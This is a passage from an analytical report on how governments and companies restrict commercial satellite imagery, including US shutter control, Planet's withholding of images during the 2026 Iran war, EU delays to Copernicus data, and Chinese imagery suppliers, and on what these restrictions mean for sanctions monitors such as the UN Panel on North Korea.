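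The government's first draft of the new rule, in 2019, sorted satellites by the risk they posed to national security. Companies complained that almost all commercial systems would count as high-risk. The final version instead sorted them by whether comparable imagery was available from foreign sources, and it dropped most permanent restrictions. According to an industry representative quoted by the news site Breaking Defense, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies lost a hard fight over shutter control.

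The Defense or State Department can still restrict the most advanced systems, those in Tier 3, by requiring temporary conditions for one year. The conditions can be extended twice, by up to a year each time, and any further extension needs a personal request from one of the two secretaries. Companies complained particularly about restrictions on rapid revisits to the same place, and told Breaking Defense that the security agencies were trying to regain control they had lost.

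On 19 July 2023, three years after the new rule took effect, the first set of temporary conditions expired and NOAA removed 39 of them from licences. A Commerce official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the Pentagon had not made a compelling case for keeping them. NOAA did not publish the details of each condition because it had written them for individual companies. Shutter control remained in place, and a Tier 3 company still has to obey a directive until officials move it to Tier 1.

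In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed about 800 of NOAA's roughly 13,000 staff. *Firings sap NOAA office responsible for licensing remote sensing satellite firms* (Breaking Defense, 2025) cites people who dealt with the licensing office as saying that its head, Sarah Brothers, was among those dismissed. By March the agency was taking back some officials, including Dmitry Poisik, who ran a separate programme to prevent satellite collisions (Breaking Defense, 2025).

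Fewer staff would not make a directive much harder to issue, because the Pentagon or the State Department makes the decision and Commerce passes it on. New licences are also partly protected from delay. If Commerce has not decided within 60 days of accepting a complete application, the applicant can demand a licence, and officials then have three days to grant it or produce specific evidence against the applicant. No such deadline applies to companies' existing tiers, so an understaffed office might take longer to notice that foreign competitors had caught up, leaving American companies under shutter control for longer than the rule intends.

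### The permanent limit on images of Israel

Israel is the only country with its own limit in every American imaging licence, including those in Tier 1. The limit comes from the Kyl-Bingaman amendment, a 1996 law. Under it, the US government may license the collection or release of images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those available from commercial sources. The same limit applies to images that the government declassifies.

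Unlike shutter control, the amendment applies without a declared emergency or an order. It limits the detail in images of Israel but does not ban them, and it lasts until Congress repeals it. The Secretary of Commerce publishes the permitted resolution, which also applies to products that companies derive from their images.

For years the resolution limit was 2 m. In 2020 the Commerce Department changed it to 0.4 m after finding that comparable foreign images were readily and consistently available, according to New Space Economy's *Censorship and Commercial Earth Observation* (2026). A 100-metre ship spans 50 pixels at 2 m and 250 at 0.4 m. By the usual rule of thumb, an analyst could see the hull's outline at 2 m and pick out some of the hatches and cranes at 0.4 m.

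North Korea has no comparable protection, so the amendment did not affect the Panel. But it shows that Congress can restrict detailed commercial imaging of a friendly country in peacetime. A future monitor whose subjects included American allies would have to account for that possibility.

### Has the government ever issued a directive?

The US government has probably never used shutter control. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* reported in January 2002 that the government had never invoked it. In 2021 Doug Loverro, a former head of space policy at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that the regulatory power had still not been used. In April 2026, during the war with Iran, the government asked companies to withhold images but did not order them to, according to KeepTrack's *Planet Labs Blackout* (2026).

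Commerce could issue a directive secretly, since it has to notify the companies but not the public. The directive would be difficult to hide for long, however, because customers would notice if several American companies stopped supplying new images of the same place on the same day.

Loverro said the government held back because it was unclear how much it might owe companies for their losses, and because news organisations would probably have sued over a broad ban and might have won.

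The U.S. Code allows the Commerce Department to make other agencies reimburse a company for technical changes that those agencies demand on national security grounds. The payment can cover extra costs and development costs that the company can no longer recover. It can't cover anticipated profits, so it would not compensate a company that lost a month of sales because of a directive.

### The First Amendment objection

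The constitutional objection to shutter control is that it is a prior restraint, which means the government stops publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts very rarely allow prior restraints because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them.

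According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of shutter control argue that the government should have to prove that a restriction would prevent loss of life, rather than cite a general fear for national security. Defenders answer that national security justifies a restriction even if officials cannot specify the danger in advance. An army may not know which image would reveal its plans until the enemy has acted on it.

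Foreign policy is a weaker ground for a directive. Some critics called the term too vague and wanted to limit it to protecting international obligations, or American diplomats and their operations, but the 2020 rule kept "foreign policy interests" as a ground.

Courts have generally protected publication more strongly than information gathering, so the government might find it easier to defend a ban on taking pictures than a ban on releasing pictures already taken. Restricting imaging for a few days around troops preparing an attack would also be easier to defend than restricting images of coal ships for months to protect diplomatic talks.

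No court has decided these questions, because the government has not given anyone a directive to challenge.

### Buying the images instead

In 2001, the US government avoided a court case by buying exclusive rights to commercial images of the war zone in Afghanistan. The National Imagery and Mapping Agency (later the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency) bought the rights just after American bombing began. The seller was Space Imaging, which owned Ikonos 2, a satellite with a resolution of 0.82 m. The contract ran for 30 days from October, and the agency extended it for another 30 in November. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency also decided which images the public could see.

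This kind of purchase is called buy-to-deny, or "checkbook shutter control". The company has little reason to sue, because it keeps its income and has agreed to the terms. Critics said the purpose was to control what the public learned about the war. The method works only if the buyer can secure every useful source. Loverro told Breaking Defense that when the United States invaded Iraq less than two years later, the agency did not try it because foreign companies were also selling images.

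However, a government could in principle buy exclusive rights from a foreign company over which it has no legal authority.

The government can also secure this right before a crisis. In 2021 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites and buys commercial images, proposed a new clause for its suppliers. According to a draft obtained by Breaking Defense, the office could claim every image a supplier took of a designated area during a limited period, and the supplier would have to withhold those images from everyone else permanently. The clause covered any of the supplier's satellites with a Commerce Department licence, so it could apply to Tier 1 systems, which directives cannot restrict.

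Breaking Defense's *Planned NRO imagery contracts to ease sharing, with one big exception* (2021) reports that the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) kept the shutter-control provision in its final request for bids. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense would have to approve its use, which Peter Muend, who ran the NRO's commercial programme, said would be "very rare". BlackSky, Maxar and Planet, which already supplied the NRO, won contracts under the new programme in 2022. The terms of those contracts may differ from those in the request.

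A permanent hold could harm sanctions monitoring more than a temporary directive, because if a directive only delays publication, the images may still reach the archive, where monitors can use them. In 2023, for example, the Panel checked a claim about digging at Yongbyon with a picture almost seven years old. Under the draft clause, a supplier could never have sold the Panel a picture taken while the government had exclusive rights to that area.

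### Canada and Germany

Canada's government also has a power close to shutter control, under the Remote Sensing Space Systems Act of 2005. The foreign minister can order a licensed company to interrupt or restrict its operations if they would harm Canada's international relations or breach its international obligations. The defence minister can do the same to protect Canada's defence or armed forces. The law has no equivalent of Tier 1, so a Canadian company remains subject to these orders even if foreign rivals sell the same images.

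Germany relies more on screening individual sales. Under its Satellite Data Security Act of 2007, a company that sells data from a high-grade imaging satellite must check whether each request is sensitive, based on how detailed the data are, what area they show, who wants them and how soon after collection the customer would receive them. If the request is sensitive, the company needs a permit from the federal export control office. The company might therefore need a permit to sell a radar image of a North Korean port within an hour of collection, but not to sell the same image to an investigator a month later.

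These foreign controls can also affect American companies, because officials in Washington consider them when deciding whether foreign data can substitute for American data. If Germany blocked its companies from selling sharp radar images of a region, and no other foreign company sold them, an American company applying for a licence to collect similar images might be placed in Tier 2 or 3 and have to obey limited-operations directives.

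## Withholding images without a legal order

During the 2026 war with Iran, Planet Labs withheld nearly four months of Middle East images from most of its non-government customers, without any known legal order. This is voluntary withholding, in which a company delays or refuses images under its own policy or because a government asks. Unlike a formal order, a request doesn't need a cabinet secretary's decision, and a government can also make one to companies whose satellites are exempt from such orders.

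### Planet's three restrictions

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by attacking Israel and American bases in the Gulf states. Reporters relied heavily on commercial satellite images to check what each side had hit. On 2 March, CNN published an image of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the strike, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article on the restrictions on satellite images.

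Four days later Planet began to restrict its images of the region, and it tightened the limits twice within a month:

| Announced | Restriction | Area | Reason Planet gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 96-hour delay | Gulf states and nearby conflict zones, but not Iran | Safety of allied personnel and civilians |
| About 9 March | 14-day delay | All of Iran, nearby allied bases, the Gulf states and existing conflict zones | The same, after consulting experts inside and outside government |
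| 4 April | Indefinite withholding of images taken since 9 March | Iran and the wider conflict region | A request from the US government |

Planet's customers normally receive images almost immediately, according to Al-Monitor's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026). The 14-day delay affected many countries besides Iran. Arana (2026), in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, reported that Planet's newest available images of an area from Egypt to the Gulf, including Turkey and Djibouti, were from 6 March.

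In its April email, Planet told customers that it expected to withhold the images until the war ended. In the meantime, it would release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*).

The backdating to 9 March suggests that people who rely on an archive can lose access to images that were already released. An image taken on 10 March should have come out of the 14-day delay on 24 March, so Planet had probably released some of these images before it withheld them. Only customers who had already downloaded them could keep using them. Images may also have been withdrawn earlier. A researcher noticed on 6 March that images of Iran's coastline, available the day before, had disappeared, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked Space Force Document Reveals Pentagon Guidance to Satellite Firms*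 (2026).

### Vantor's restrictions and the government's request

Vantor, formerly Maxar, limits access according to who the customer is. In wartime it may restrict who can order new images, or buy old ones, of areas where American and allied forces are operating or where an enemy is attacking. It also has a long-standing policy of not distributing images of American or allied bases. During the Iran war it applied such controls to parts of the Middle East and slowed its release of free images to news organisations.

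Planet kept photographing the region, so it could release the images later. But if Vantor does not let a sanctions monitor order a new image and no other customer orders one, the image may never exist.

Vantor said that it chose its controls independently and told Shakil that the US government had not contacted it. This is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement, in its email, that the government had asked every satellite imagery provider to withhold images. Planet may have overstated how many companies were asked, or officials may have seen no need to approach a company that already restricted the images they were worried about.

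Planet's account changed between March and April. In March it told Payload, in *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions*, that the 14-day delay did not result from any government request. But Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) cites three industry sources who said officials had quietly urged companies to limit public access. Planet's March statement and the sources' account could both be true if officials made their wishes known without asking Planet for a particular delay. The Pentagon declined to comment on the April request.

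The US military also tried to influence how companies described their images. In *Leaked Document*, Klippenstein published slides in which the US Space Force told satellite operators to avoid phrases such as "Target destroyed" and recommended describing what the image showed, such as a largely collapsed building surrounded by debris.

The advice is sound in itself, because a photograph of a damaged building does not show whether the equipment inside still works. The Panel's experts likewise could not treat water flowing from a reactor as proof that it was producing plutonium. But the advice came from one side in the war, and it discouraged companies from drawing conclusions about damage that the Pentagon might have preferred not to publicize.

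### What has happened since April

In May the trade publication SatNews (2026) reported, without identifying a source, that the Pentagon was reviewing images before companies released them. Planet had said only that it would release images case by case, so it is unclear whether the company or the Pentagon had the final say.

Around 5 July, Planet restored access to images taken since 9 March, the oldest of which had been unavailable for nearly four months. The release included about 250,000 high-resolution images and showed destruction at nearly 800 Iranian military sites, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). BBC News used the images to examine damage around Esfahan and Bushehr, two areas with nuclear facilities.

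Some restrictions continued or soon returned. On 9 July, *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026) summarised a New York Times investigation that found American companies were restricting sharp images of Iran and nearby areas. The investigation also found gaps outside Iran and the Gulf states, over Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete, South Sudan and an air base in California.

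By November the restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no American forces are officially stationed, according to a New York Times opinion video cited in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) confirmed on 30 November that Planet's limits affected Gaza and southern Lebanon, where researchers use the images to assess harm to civilians.

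On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) again cited the New York Times in reporting that companies were limiting access to Middle East images at the US government's request. Recent images do sometimes reach the public, such as the Planet picture of a Saudi airport, dated 18 September, in Abdel-Ghani's article. Planet may have lifted only some of its restrictions in July or tightened them again afterwards, and the published accounts fit either explanation.

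Congress may replace these informal requests with rules. The House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have the government stop companies from sharing "sensitive imagery that could harm national security" with the public, according to Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access*. The committee has also asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry, especially companies that regularly supply the government.

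Such rules would leave companies less freedom to refuse. But if the government published them, a monitor could see in advance which images it might lose, and somebody could challenge the rules in court. Outsiders have nothing to read or challenge when the request is private. A spokesperson for ICEYE, a radar satellite company, told Payload that getting the rules right would require involving companies.

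### Why companies comply

The US government is the largest customer of many of these companies. American defence and intelligence agencies provide as much as 59 per cent of revenue at some of them, according to Рудич. A source familiar with the Space Force guidance told Klippenstein that almost every company in the industry makes the vast majority of its money from government contracts. The source may have been estimating more loosely, or may also have been counting contracts with civilian agencies and foreign governments.

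Planet increasingly depends on defence and intelligence work. CJR reported that this part of its business grew by more than 50 per cent in 2025, faster than any other.

A company might comply even if nobody threatens it, because refusing could put its government work at risk. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year, $59 million of it from US defence and intelligence agencies, and withholding its Middle East images would cost it $4 million in sales to other customers. If refusing carried even a 7 per cent chance of losing all its defence and intelligence work, the expected loss would be about $4.1 million, slightly more than the cost of complying.

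A company can withhold images from the public without selling less to the government. Planet's US military customers continued to receive images without delay, according to a report in The Conversation that IBTimes UK cites.

Companies also depend on the government for their licences. If a company refuses a request, officials may be able to issue a formal order, and the company may later need their approval for a new satellite or a better camera. Nothing published shows that officials threatened any company's licence, but managers might still worry about it.

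Fear of liability may have influenced the companies too. If an enemy used a company's image to plan an attack, the victims' families might sue, and the company would face public anger. But in their public statements on the war, Planet and Vantor talked about protecting soldiers and civilians and did not mention lawsuits. Vantor told Defense One (2026) that it wanted to avoid increasing the risk to civilians and allied forces.

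Concern for safety could be the real reason companies withheld images, because many people would hesitate to sell a fresh picture of an air base under attack. It is hard to tell how much money mattered, since both motives led to the same decision. A case in which a company refused a government request would help separate the two, but companies have little reason to publicise one.

### The security case

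A recent image of an air base can show an attacker where aircraft are parked. After a strike, another image can show whether the missile hit its target and whether a second strike is needed. These uses give armies a legitimate reason to want some images withheld during a war.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, argued that this danger was real. In the committee's *Airbus Space Likely Provided Satellite Imagery of US Military Assets to China*, he described how a Chinese company had published images of a base with labels identifying the types of aircraft Iran later destroyed there. He said a technical analysis pointed to satellites of Airbus, the European aerospace company, as the most likely source of the images.

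The order of events fits his argument but does not prove that Iran used the images. SatNews reported that forces in the region had used commercial images to guide attacks early in the war, again without identifying a source. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company, and noted that Iran had its own satellite data. It also cited reports that Iran received images from China and targeting data from Russia.

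Withholding American images could have protected people only if those images were sharper or more frequent than the ones Iran had from elsewhere, or showed places its other sources had missed.

Even people who accept the security argument disagree about how long a company needs to withhold an image. Sam Lair, a weapons proliferation researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem and that he was not sure an indefinite hold does. He is probably right about aircraft and troops, which can move well within two weeks. His argument is weaker for large fixed equipment, because a two-week-old image could still reveal that a radar had survived an attack, and the enemy could then strike it again.

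Security is also a weaker reason to withhold images of damage inside Iran. Iran's government can send people to look at its own bombed buildings, so withholding the images does little to keep the information from it. Security may justify withholding some images, such as those that show American forces operating inside the country, but these would be far fewer than the images covered by a restriction on the whole of Iran.

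### What journalists and researchers lost

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people. President Trump denied that the United States was involved. News organisations used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos to identify the weapon as probably an American Tomahawk. Several later reported that a US military investigation had also found the United States responsible, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

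If Planet's 14-day delay had already been in force, journalists would have had to wait until 14 March for an image from that day. Benjamin Strick, who investigates conflicts using public sources, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people still dispute what happened. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, told GIJN that without recent images his team had to qualify its findings more carefully.

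The indefinite withholding went further, because journalists could not count on checking a disputed claim against the images later. Some critics doubted that security was the main purpose. Lair guessed that officials wanted to prevent further embarrassing discoveries. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that studies space policy, thought the restriction affected public understanding more than the battlefield (Gohd, 2026, *'It probably will start a precedent'*). The restriction included Iran's own territory, which gives these critics some support, but no published document shows that officials wanted to avoid embarrassment.

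Recent American images were unavailable, so the Washington Post used pictures released by Iran. Its reporters located 128 of them and checked 109 against images from a European satellite programme (Kelevitch, 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). They found that Iran had damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites.

Iran had an obvious reason to publish images of its hits but not its misses, so nobody could calculate its missiles' hit rate from them. In older Planet images, the Post also found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran's images did not show. More recent Planet images would have allowed a more complete and precise count.

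With real images withheld, others published fakes. IBTimes UK cites researchers who found Iranian state-aligned media using an unrelated Google Earth picture that had been altered with AI to show a "destroyed" American radar.

The restrictions also affected work much like the Panel's. Logan Williams of Bellingcat told CJR that Planet's frequent images had helped his team follow ships smuggling stolen grain. Like North Korean tankers, these ships often hide or falsify their positions.

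### Gaza and Ukraine

Planet had already imposed a 30-day delay on images of Gaza during the war between Israel and Hamas, which lasted from October 2023 to a ceasefire in October 2025, but it continued to photograph the territory extensively, according to Arana. Maxar also began to limit or delay its images of the area, CJR reported.

Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, called the limits during the Iran war "business as usual" and said the only difference was that the public knew about them. Samson thought it was the first time a company had restricted such a large region. Both can be right, since companies had used the method before, but over smaller areas.

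In March 2025, after President Trump paused military aid and intelligence sharing, the US government temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified commercial images that American agencies had bought. The government controlled the service Ukraine was using, so no satellite company had to refuse a sale.

The Panel was better protected from such a suspension because the UN bought its own subscriptions. Research groups that get images through a partnership with an American agency could lose them, as Ukraine did. A government in the MSMT could also lose them if it relies on images from the United States.

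Ukraine has also asked for restrictions, and in May 2024 it announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory because it feared Russia would use them. A state under attack has good reason to ask for this, but a company could agree to the same terms with a government that wanted to hide smuggling in its ports.

### Would a delay have affected the Panel's last report?

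Planet took the Panel's image of the new reactor at Yongbyon on 17 December 2023. The Panel's last report covered events up to 26 January 2024, 40 days later. Applying each of Planet's restrictions to this image gives the following results:

| Restriction | When the Panel could have obtained the image | Time left before 26 January |
|---|---|---|
| 96 hours | 21 December 2023 | 36 days |
| 14 days | 31 December 2023 | 26 days |
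| 30 days, as in Gaza | 16 January 2024 | 10 days |
| Indefinite | When the restriction ended or Planet made an exception | None, if the restriction was still in force |

None of the fixed delays would have kept the image out of the report. Even a somewhat longer delay might not have, because the Panel may have been able to add a December image until it finished the report on 7 March.

An indefinite withholding like the one in 2026 would have kept the Yongbyon image out of the Panel's last report. If the Panel had waited as long as customers waited for Planet's images of 9 March, it would have received the image in mid-April 2024. By then it had published that report, and its mandate was about to expire. The Panel could still have reported what the IAEA said about the reactor, but a sceptical reader would not have had this image to buy and examine.

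Even a short delay in releasing images could ruin an attempt to stop a ship. At 10 knots, a ship covers 960 nautical miles in 96 hours, more than twice the distance from Nampo in North Korea to Lianyungang in China. A coal ship could therefore arrive and start unloading before anyone saw an image of it being loaded.

The United States had little reason to withhold images of Yongbyon in December 2023, since it supported the Panel and wanted North Korea's violations exposed. It would have a much stronger reason in a military crisis in Korea, because it has troops in South Korea and Japan. The restricted zone could also extend far beyond North Korea. In March 2026 Planet's zone stretched about 3,000 kilometres from Turkey to Djibouti. A zone of that width centred on Pyongyang would include Japan, Vladivostok and China's coast as far as Shanghai, and so would cover many of the ports and waters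 that matter for sanctions.

Planet's case-by-case exceptions might help a monitor in such a crisis, since there is a good case that a UN investigation is in the public interest. But whoever approved the exceptions would be choosing which evidence the monitor could see. They might release a picture of a North Korean missile site and withhold one of smugglers using an ally's port. To know what it was missing, the monitor would need a list of every image the company had taken, including the ones it would not sell.

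## Other sources of imagery and who could switch them off

A sanctions monitor that loses its American images can look for a supplier in another country. There are far more such suppliers now than when the Panel began work in 2009. Until the early 2010s, only states could photograph places both often and in metre-level detail, according to Duveiller (2026), writing for the French institute Ifri.

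The main alternatives differ in how sharp their images are, how often they look and who could stop them. The figures for detail and frequency are approximate and come from the operators' own descriptions:

| Source | Sharpest detail | Can it identify a ship? | How often it can look | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 (EU) | 10 m, optical | No, only detect one | Every two to five days | The EU |
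| Sentinel-1 (EU) | 20 m, radar | No, only detect a large one | About once a week | The EU |
| Airbus (Europe) | 0.3 m, optical | Yes | About once a day | Airbus or the French government |
| ICEYE (Finland) | 0.25 m, radar | Often, if AIS data suggest a candidate | Several times a day | ICEYE or the Finnish government |
| South Korean satellites | 0.3 to 0.5 m, optical | Yes | Every few days | The operator or the South Korean government |
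| Japanese satellites | Under 0.5 m, radar | Often, if AIS data suggest a candidate | Every few days | The operator or the Japanese government |
| Chang Guang (China) | 0.5 m, optical | Usually | Many times a day | Chang Guang or the Chinese government |

The commercial satellites can capture images this often only if somebody orders them, and optical satellites also need a clear sky. None of these sources can reliably show what a building is for, as the Panel found at Kangson.

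### Europe's free images

The Sentinel satellites belong to Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, which releases their images for free. They take images according to a fixed plan, so their coverage doesn't depend on which places Western customers already suspect. Sentinel-2 covers land and coastal waters but not most of the open sea, where many tankers meet.

A Sentinel-2 image is too coarse to identify a ship, but an analyst can compare the ships in it with AIS records from the same minute. If a ship has no matching signal, its crew may have turned off the transmitter, and the analyst can order a sharper image if the ship is still there.

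During the Iran war, Copernicus at first seemed to be the source that nobody would switch off. ISS Tracker's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* reports that European firms rushed to see whether they could replace the missing American images. It also quotes an industry figure who was pleased that Copernicus had kept working without restrictions.

That changed on 13 July 2026, when the EU agreed to hold back Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data for 24 hours. US officials had asked Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, on 26 May to delay the release of Sentinel images, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). Al Arabiya describes the affected area as the Gulf, but Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* says the decision covers only part of the Sea of Oman, outside the Strait of Hormuz.

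The delay would not have affected a Panel report, but it could matter to a navy, because a coal ship could cover more than half the voyage from Nampo to Lianyungang in 24 hours. During most of 2023, Sentinel-1 images usually appeared within three hours, according to Geoawesome.

The EU's procedure was slower and more open than a private request to a company. It took 48 days. A committee of member states' representatives considered the request, and the EU published its decision in its official journal. But it did not publish the exact boundary or an end date, and the European Commission said the delay would last as long as necessary. Geoawesome found no public evidence that anyone had used Sentinel data to threaten European or allied operations.

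The EU did not have to change the law because its rules already allow such restrictions for security reasons. A future monitor could therefore lose prompt access to free European images because of a US government request, as happened with American images.

### Companies in Europe, South Korea and Japan

Airbus sells images about as sharp as the best American ones, and a US limited-operations directive does not bind it. But American politicians can still pressure it. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the congressman who linked Airbus to published images of American bases, asked the Pentagon for assurance that Airbus had stopped supplying images in ways that could endanger American troops. According to Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, he also urged voluntary limits to keep such images from Chinese buyers.

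ICEYE is Finnish, but it has an American subsidiary that supplies radar data to the US National Reconnaissance Office (NRO). In June 2025 the subsidiary joined Maxar, Planet Labs and others in asking Congress to reverse planned cuts to the NRO's purchases, according to Breaking Defense's *Commercial ISR satellite operators petition Congress to reverse NRO cuts* (2025). ICEYE therefore has some of the same financial reasons as Planet to agree to an American request to withhold images, even those it sells from Finland.

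South Korea and Japan have the strongest reasons to expose North Korean smuggling, and both belong to the MSMT. That makes their satellite operators willing suppliers in peacetime, though Russia would probably dismiss their images as partisan. But both countries host American troops, so in a military crisis in Korea their governments would want to hide the same bases as Washington and might restrict images at the same time.

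Partnerships between companies can also make the supply of imagery look more varied than it is. Aviation Week reports that Airbus has teamed up with Synspective, a Japanese radar company. If one company resells the other's images, a monitor could buy from both and receive pictures from the same satellite.

### Chinese companies and the Iran war

Chang Guang Satellite Technology runs Jilin-1, China's largest fleet of imaging satellites. The fleet has more than 150 satellites, and the company plans to have 300, according to The Wall Street Journal. The United States cannot order the company to stop taking pictures, and its satellites could keep photographing an area even if American companies withheld their own images of it.

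On 8 May 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Chang Guang and two other Chinese companies over the Iran war. The US State Department's *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026) makes a different accusation against each:

- Chang Guang collected images of American and allied bases to meet Iranian requests.
- The Earth Eye provided satellite images to Iran.
- MizarVision published images that showed American military activity.

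Anyone could check the third accusation, because MizarVision posted the images online. The other two are harder to assess because the State Department did not publish its evidence with them, but they fit earlier accusations. The United States had already sanctioned Chang Guang in December 2023, and the State Department says the company also gave images to the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Kasapoglu, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, writes that Chinese satellite companies also supported Wagner, the Russian mercenary group, in Ukraine.

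The sanctions did not stop the companies from seeking publicity. EurAsian Times reports that MizarVision flaunted the sanctions. *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Chang Guang published pictures of the two companies' California headquarters in June and called them routine satellite news.

In September, US officials said Iran had obtained sharp images from Chinese sources before missiles hit a base in Jordan and killed three American soldiers. China denied involvement, according to Ynet's *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Chinese satellite intel helped Iran target US bases, track Hormuz ships* (2026) describes a report that Chinese data also helped Iran track ships through the Strait of Hormuz. If that is true, Chinese companies can supply the kind of ship tracking that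 a sanctions monitor needs.

### A Chinese seller with Western pictures

MizarVision owns no satellites and uses AI to analyse other companies' images. Its February 2026 pictures of American bases probably came from Western satellites. The company told the South China Morning Post that it used both Western and Chinese commercial sources, but would not say which source supplied each image.

Hu Bo, a maritime strategist at Peking University, told Pekingnology that he was "100% sure" the pictures did not come from Chinese satellites. He had compared the time and viewing angle of the images with the published orbits of Chinese satellites and found that none had been in the right place. An expert working with Moolenaar's committee ran a similar simulation and found that Airbus satellites could have taken the pictures.

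The committee also relied on a process of elimination. Planet said MizarVision was not a customer and Planet's satellites had not taken the pictures. Vantor said it sold nothing to Chinese entities, and Airbus did not respond to a request for comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fox News' *Satellite images may have tipped off Iran before US base attack* notes that Moolenaar's letter does not establish how MizarVision got the images, which could have passed through several resellers.

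Moolenaar's letter claims that Chinese satellites cannot show details smaller than a metre, but Chinese operators have advertised half-metre images for years, so this part of the case is weak. The argument from orbits is much stronger, provided the timestamps on the images were genuine.

The same kind of resale could mislead a monitor. Suppose it buys an Airbus image of a coal ship from a seller in Europe and another from a Chinese dealer. It might report that a Western and a Chinese source agreed, when both images came from Airbus. To avoid this, the monitor needs to know which satellite took each image and when, as well as who sold it.

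### Would a Chinese company supply a sanctions monitor?

Chang Guang's images would be especially valuable to a body like the Panel because China would find them harder to dismiss as Western information. But the company would probably not sell images that embarrassed its government. Some Chinese AIS suppliers stopped serving foreign customers in 2021 without any published order.

The company might be more willing to sell images of a Russian port, or of North Korean waters during an American blackout. It would then fill gaps left by Western companies, which would cover the Chinese coast.

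American sanctions generally forbid Americans to do business with Chang Guang, so a research group in Washington could not simply buy its images. The UN is not an American company, but its banks and contractors might refuse to handle a payment to the company. China in Space predicted in *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* that the sanctions would have little real effect. That may be right about Chang Guang's sales in China and Iran, but the sanctions could affect its sales to Western investigators much more.

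### International analysts who depend on the same satellites

Three international bodies have their own image analysts, but none of them owns a satellite that can identify a ship:

| Body | Whom it serves | Where its images come from |
|---|---|---|
| UNOSAT, the UN's satellite centre in Geneva | UN agencies and member states, often after disasters | Free public images, and commercial ones that it buys or receives as donations |
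| EU Satellite Centre, near Madrid | EU institutions and governments, and some international organisations | Commercial companies, Copernicus and some European governments' satellites |
| The IAEA's imagery analysts, in Vienna | The agency's nuclear inspectors | Mostly commercial companies |

An international analyst can protect a finding from biased interpretation. If UNOSAT and an American research group disagree about a picture, readers have a reason to look at it again. But if Planet withholds the picture, both may lose access to it, unless Planet makes an exception for the UN.

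IAEA inspectors also rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to supplement their own limited information when they look for secret nuclear sites, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). A government can therefore influence where the IAEA looks even if it doesn't control the images the IAEA buys.

The EU Satellite Centre has the most varied supply of the three because some European governments share images from their own satellites. The Western European Union, a defence alliance, decided in 1991 to create the centre to interpret satellite images for checking disarmament agreements. The founders paid for analysts and computers but not satellites. *Confidence Building Measures Using Space Resources* (Doyle, 1998) gives the centre's first three-year budget as 38 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro), or about $43 million,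 and its planned staff as around 30.

### France's plan for a UN satellite agency

In 1978 France proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency, which would eventually give the UN satellites of its own. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing presented the proposal to the General Assembly on 25 May. At the time, the United States and the Soviet Union used spy satellites to check each other's compliance with arms agreements, and most other countries had no way to see the evidence.

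A UN group of 13 government experts studied the plan and wrote in *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (United Nations, 1979) that the agency would need images with a resolution of 3 to 5 m to find large weapons and facilities, and about 0.5 m to describe most weapons. Only a few states had 0.5 m images then. Airbus, Vantor and several others now sell images at least that sharp.

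The experts' full study followed in 1981. It called the agency possible, feasible and beneficial, and suggested that it grow in three stages. Dorn (1987), in *Peacekeeping Satellites*, gives the estimated costs in 1980 prices:

| Stage | What the agency would have | Estimated cost | Who could cut off its images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A centre to interpret images from other countries' satellites | $8 million to set up and $25–30 million a year to run, plus any images it had to buy | The countries that owned the satellites |
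| 2 | Ten ground stations to receive images directly | $60–80 million to build | The same countries |
| 3 | Three satellites of its own | About $1 billion | The agency's own members |

American consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since 1980. Adjusted for this inflation, running the first stage would cost $100–120 million a year, at least 29 times the Panel's whole request for 2024. The old estimate for the third stage is a poor guide to today's cost because imaging satellites have become much smaller and cheaper.

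### Why the superpowers opposed it

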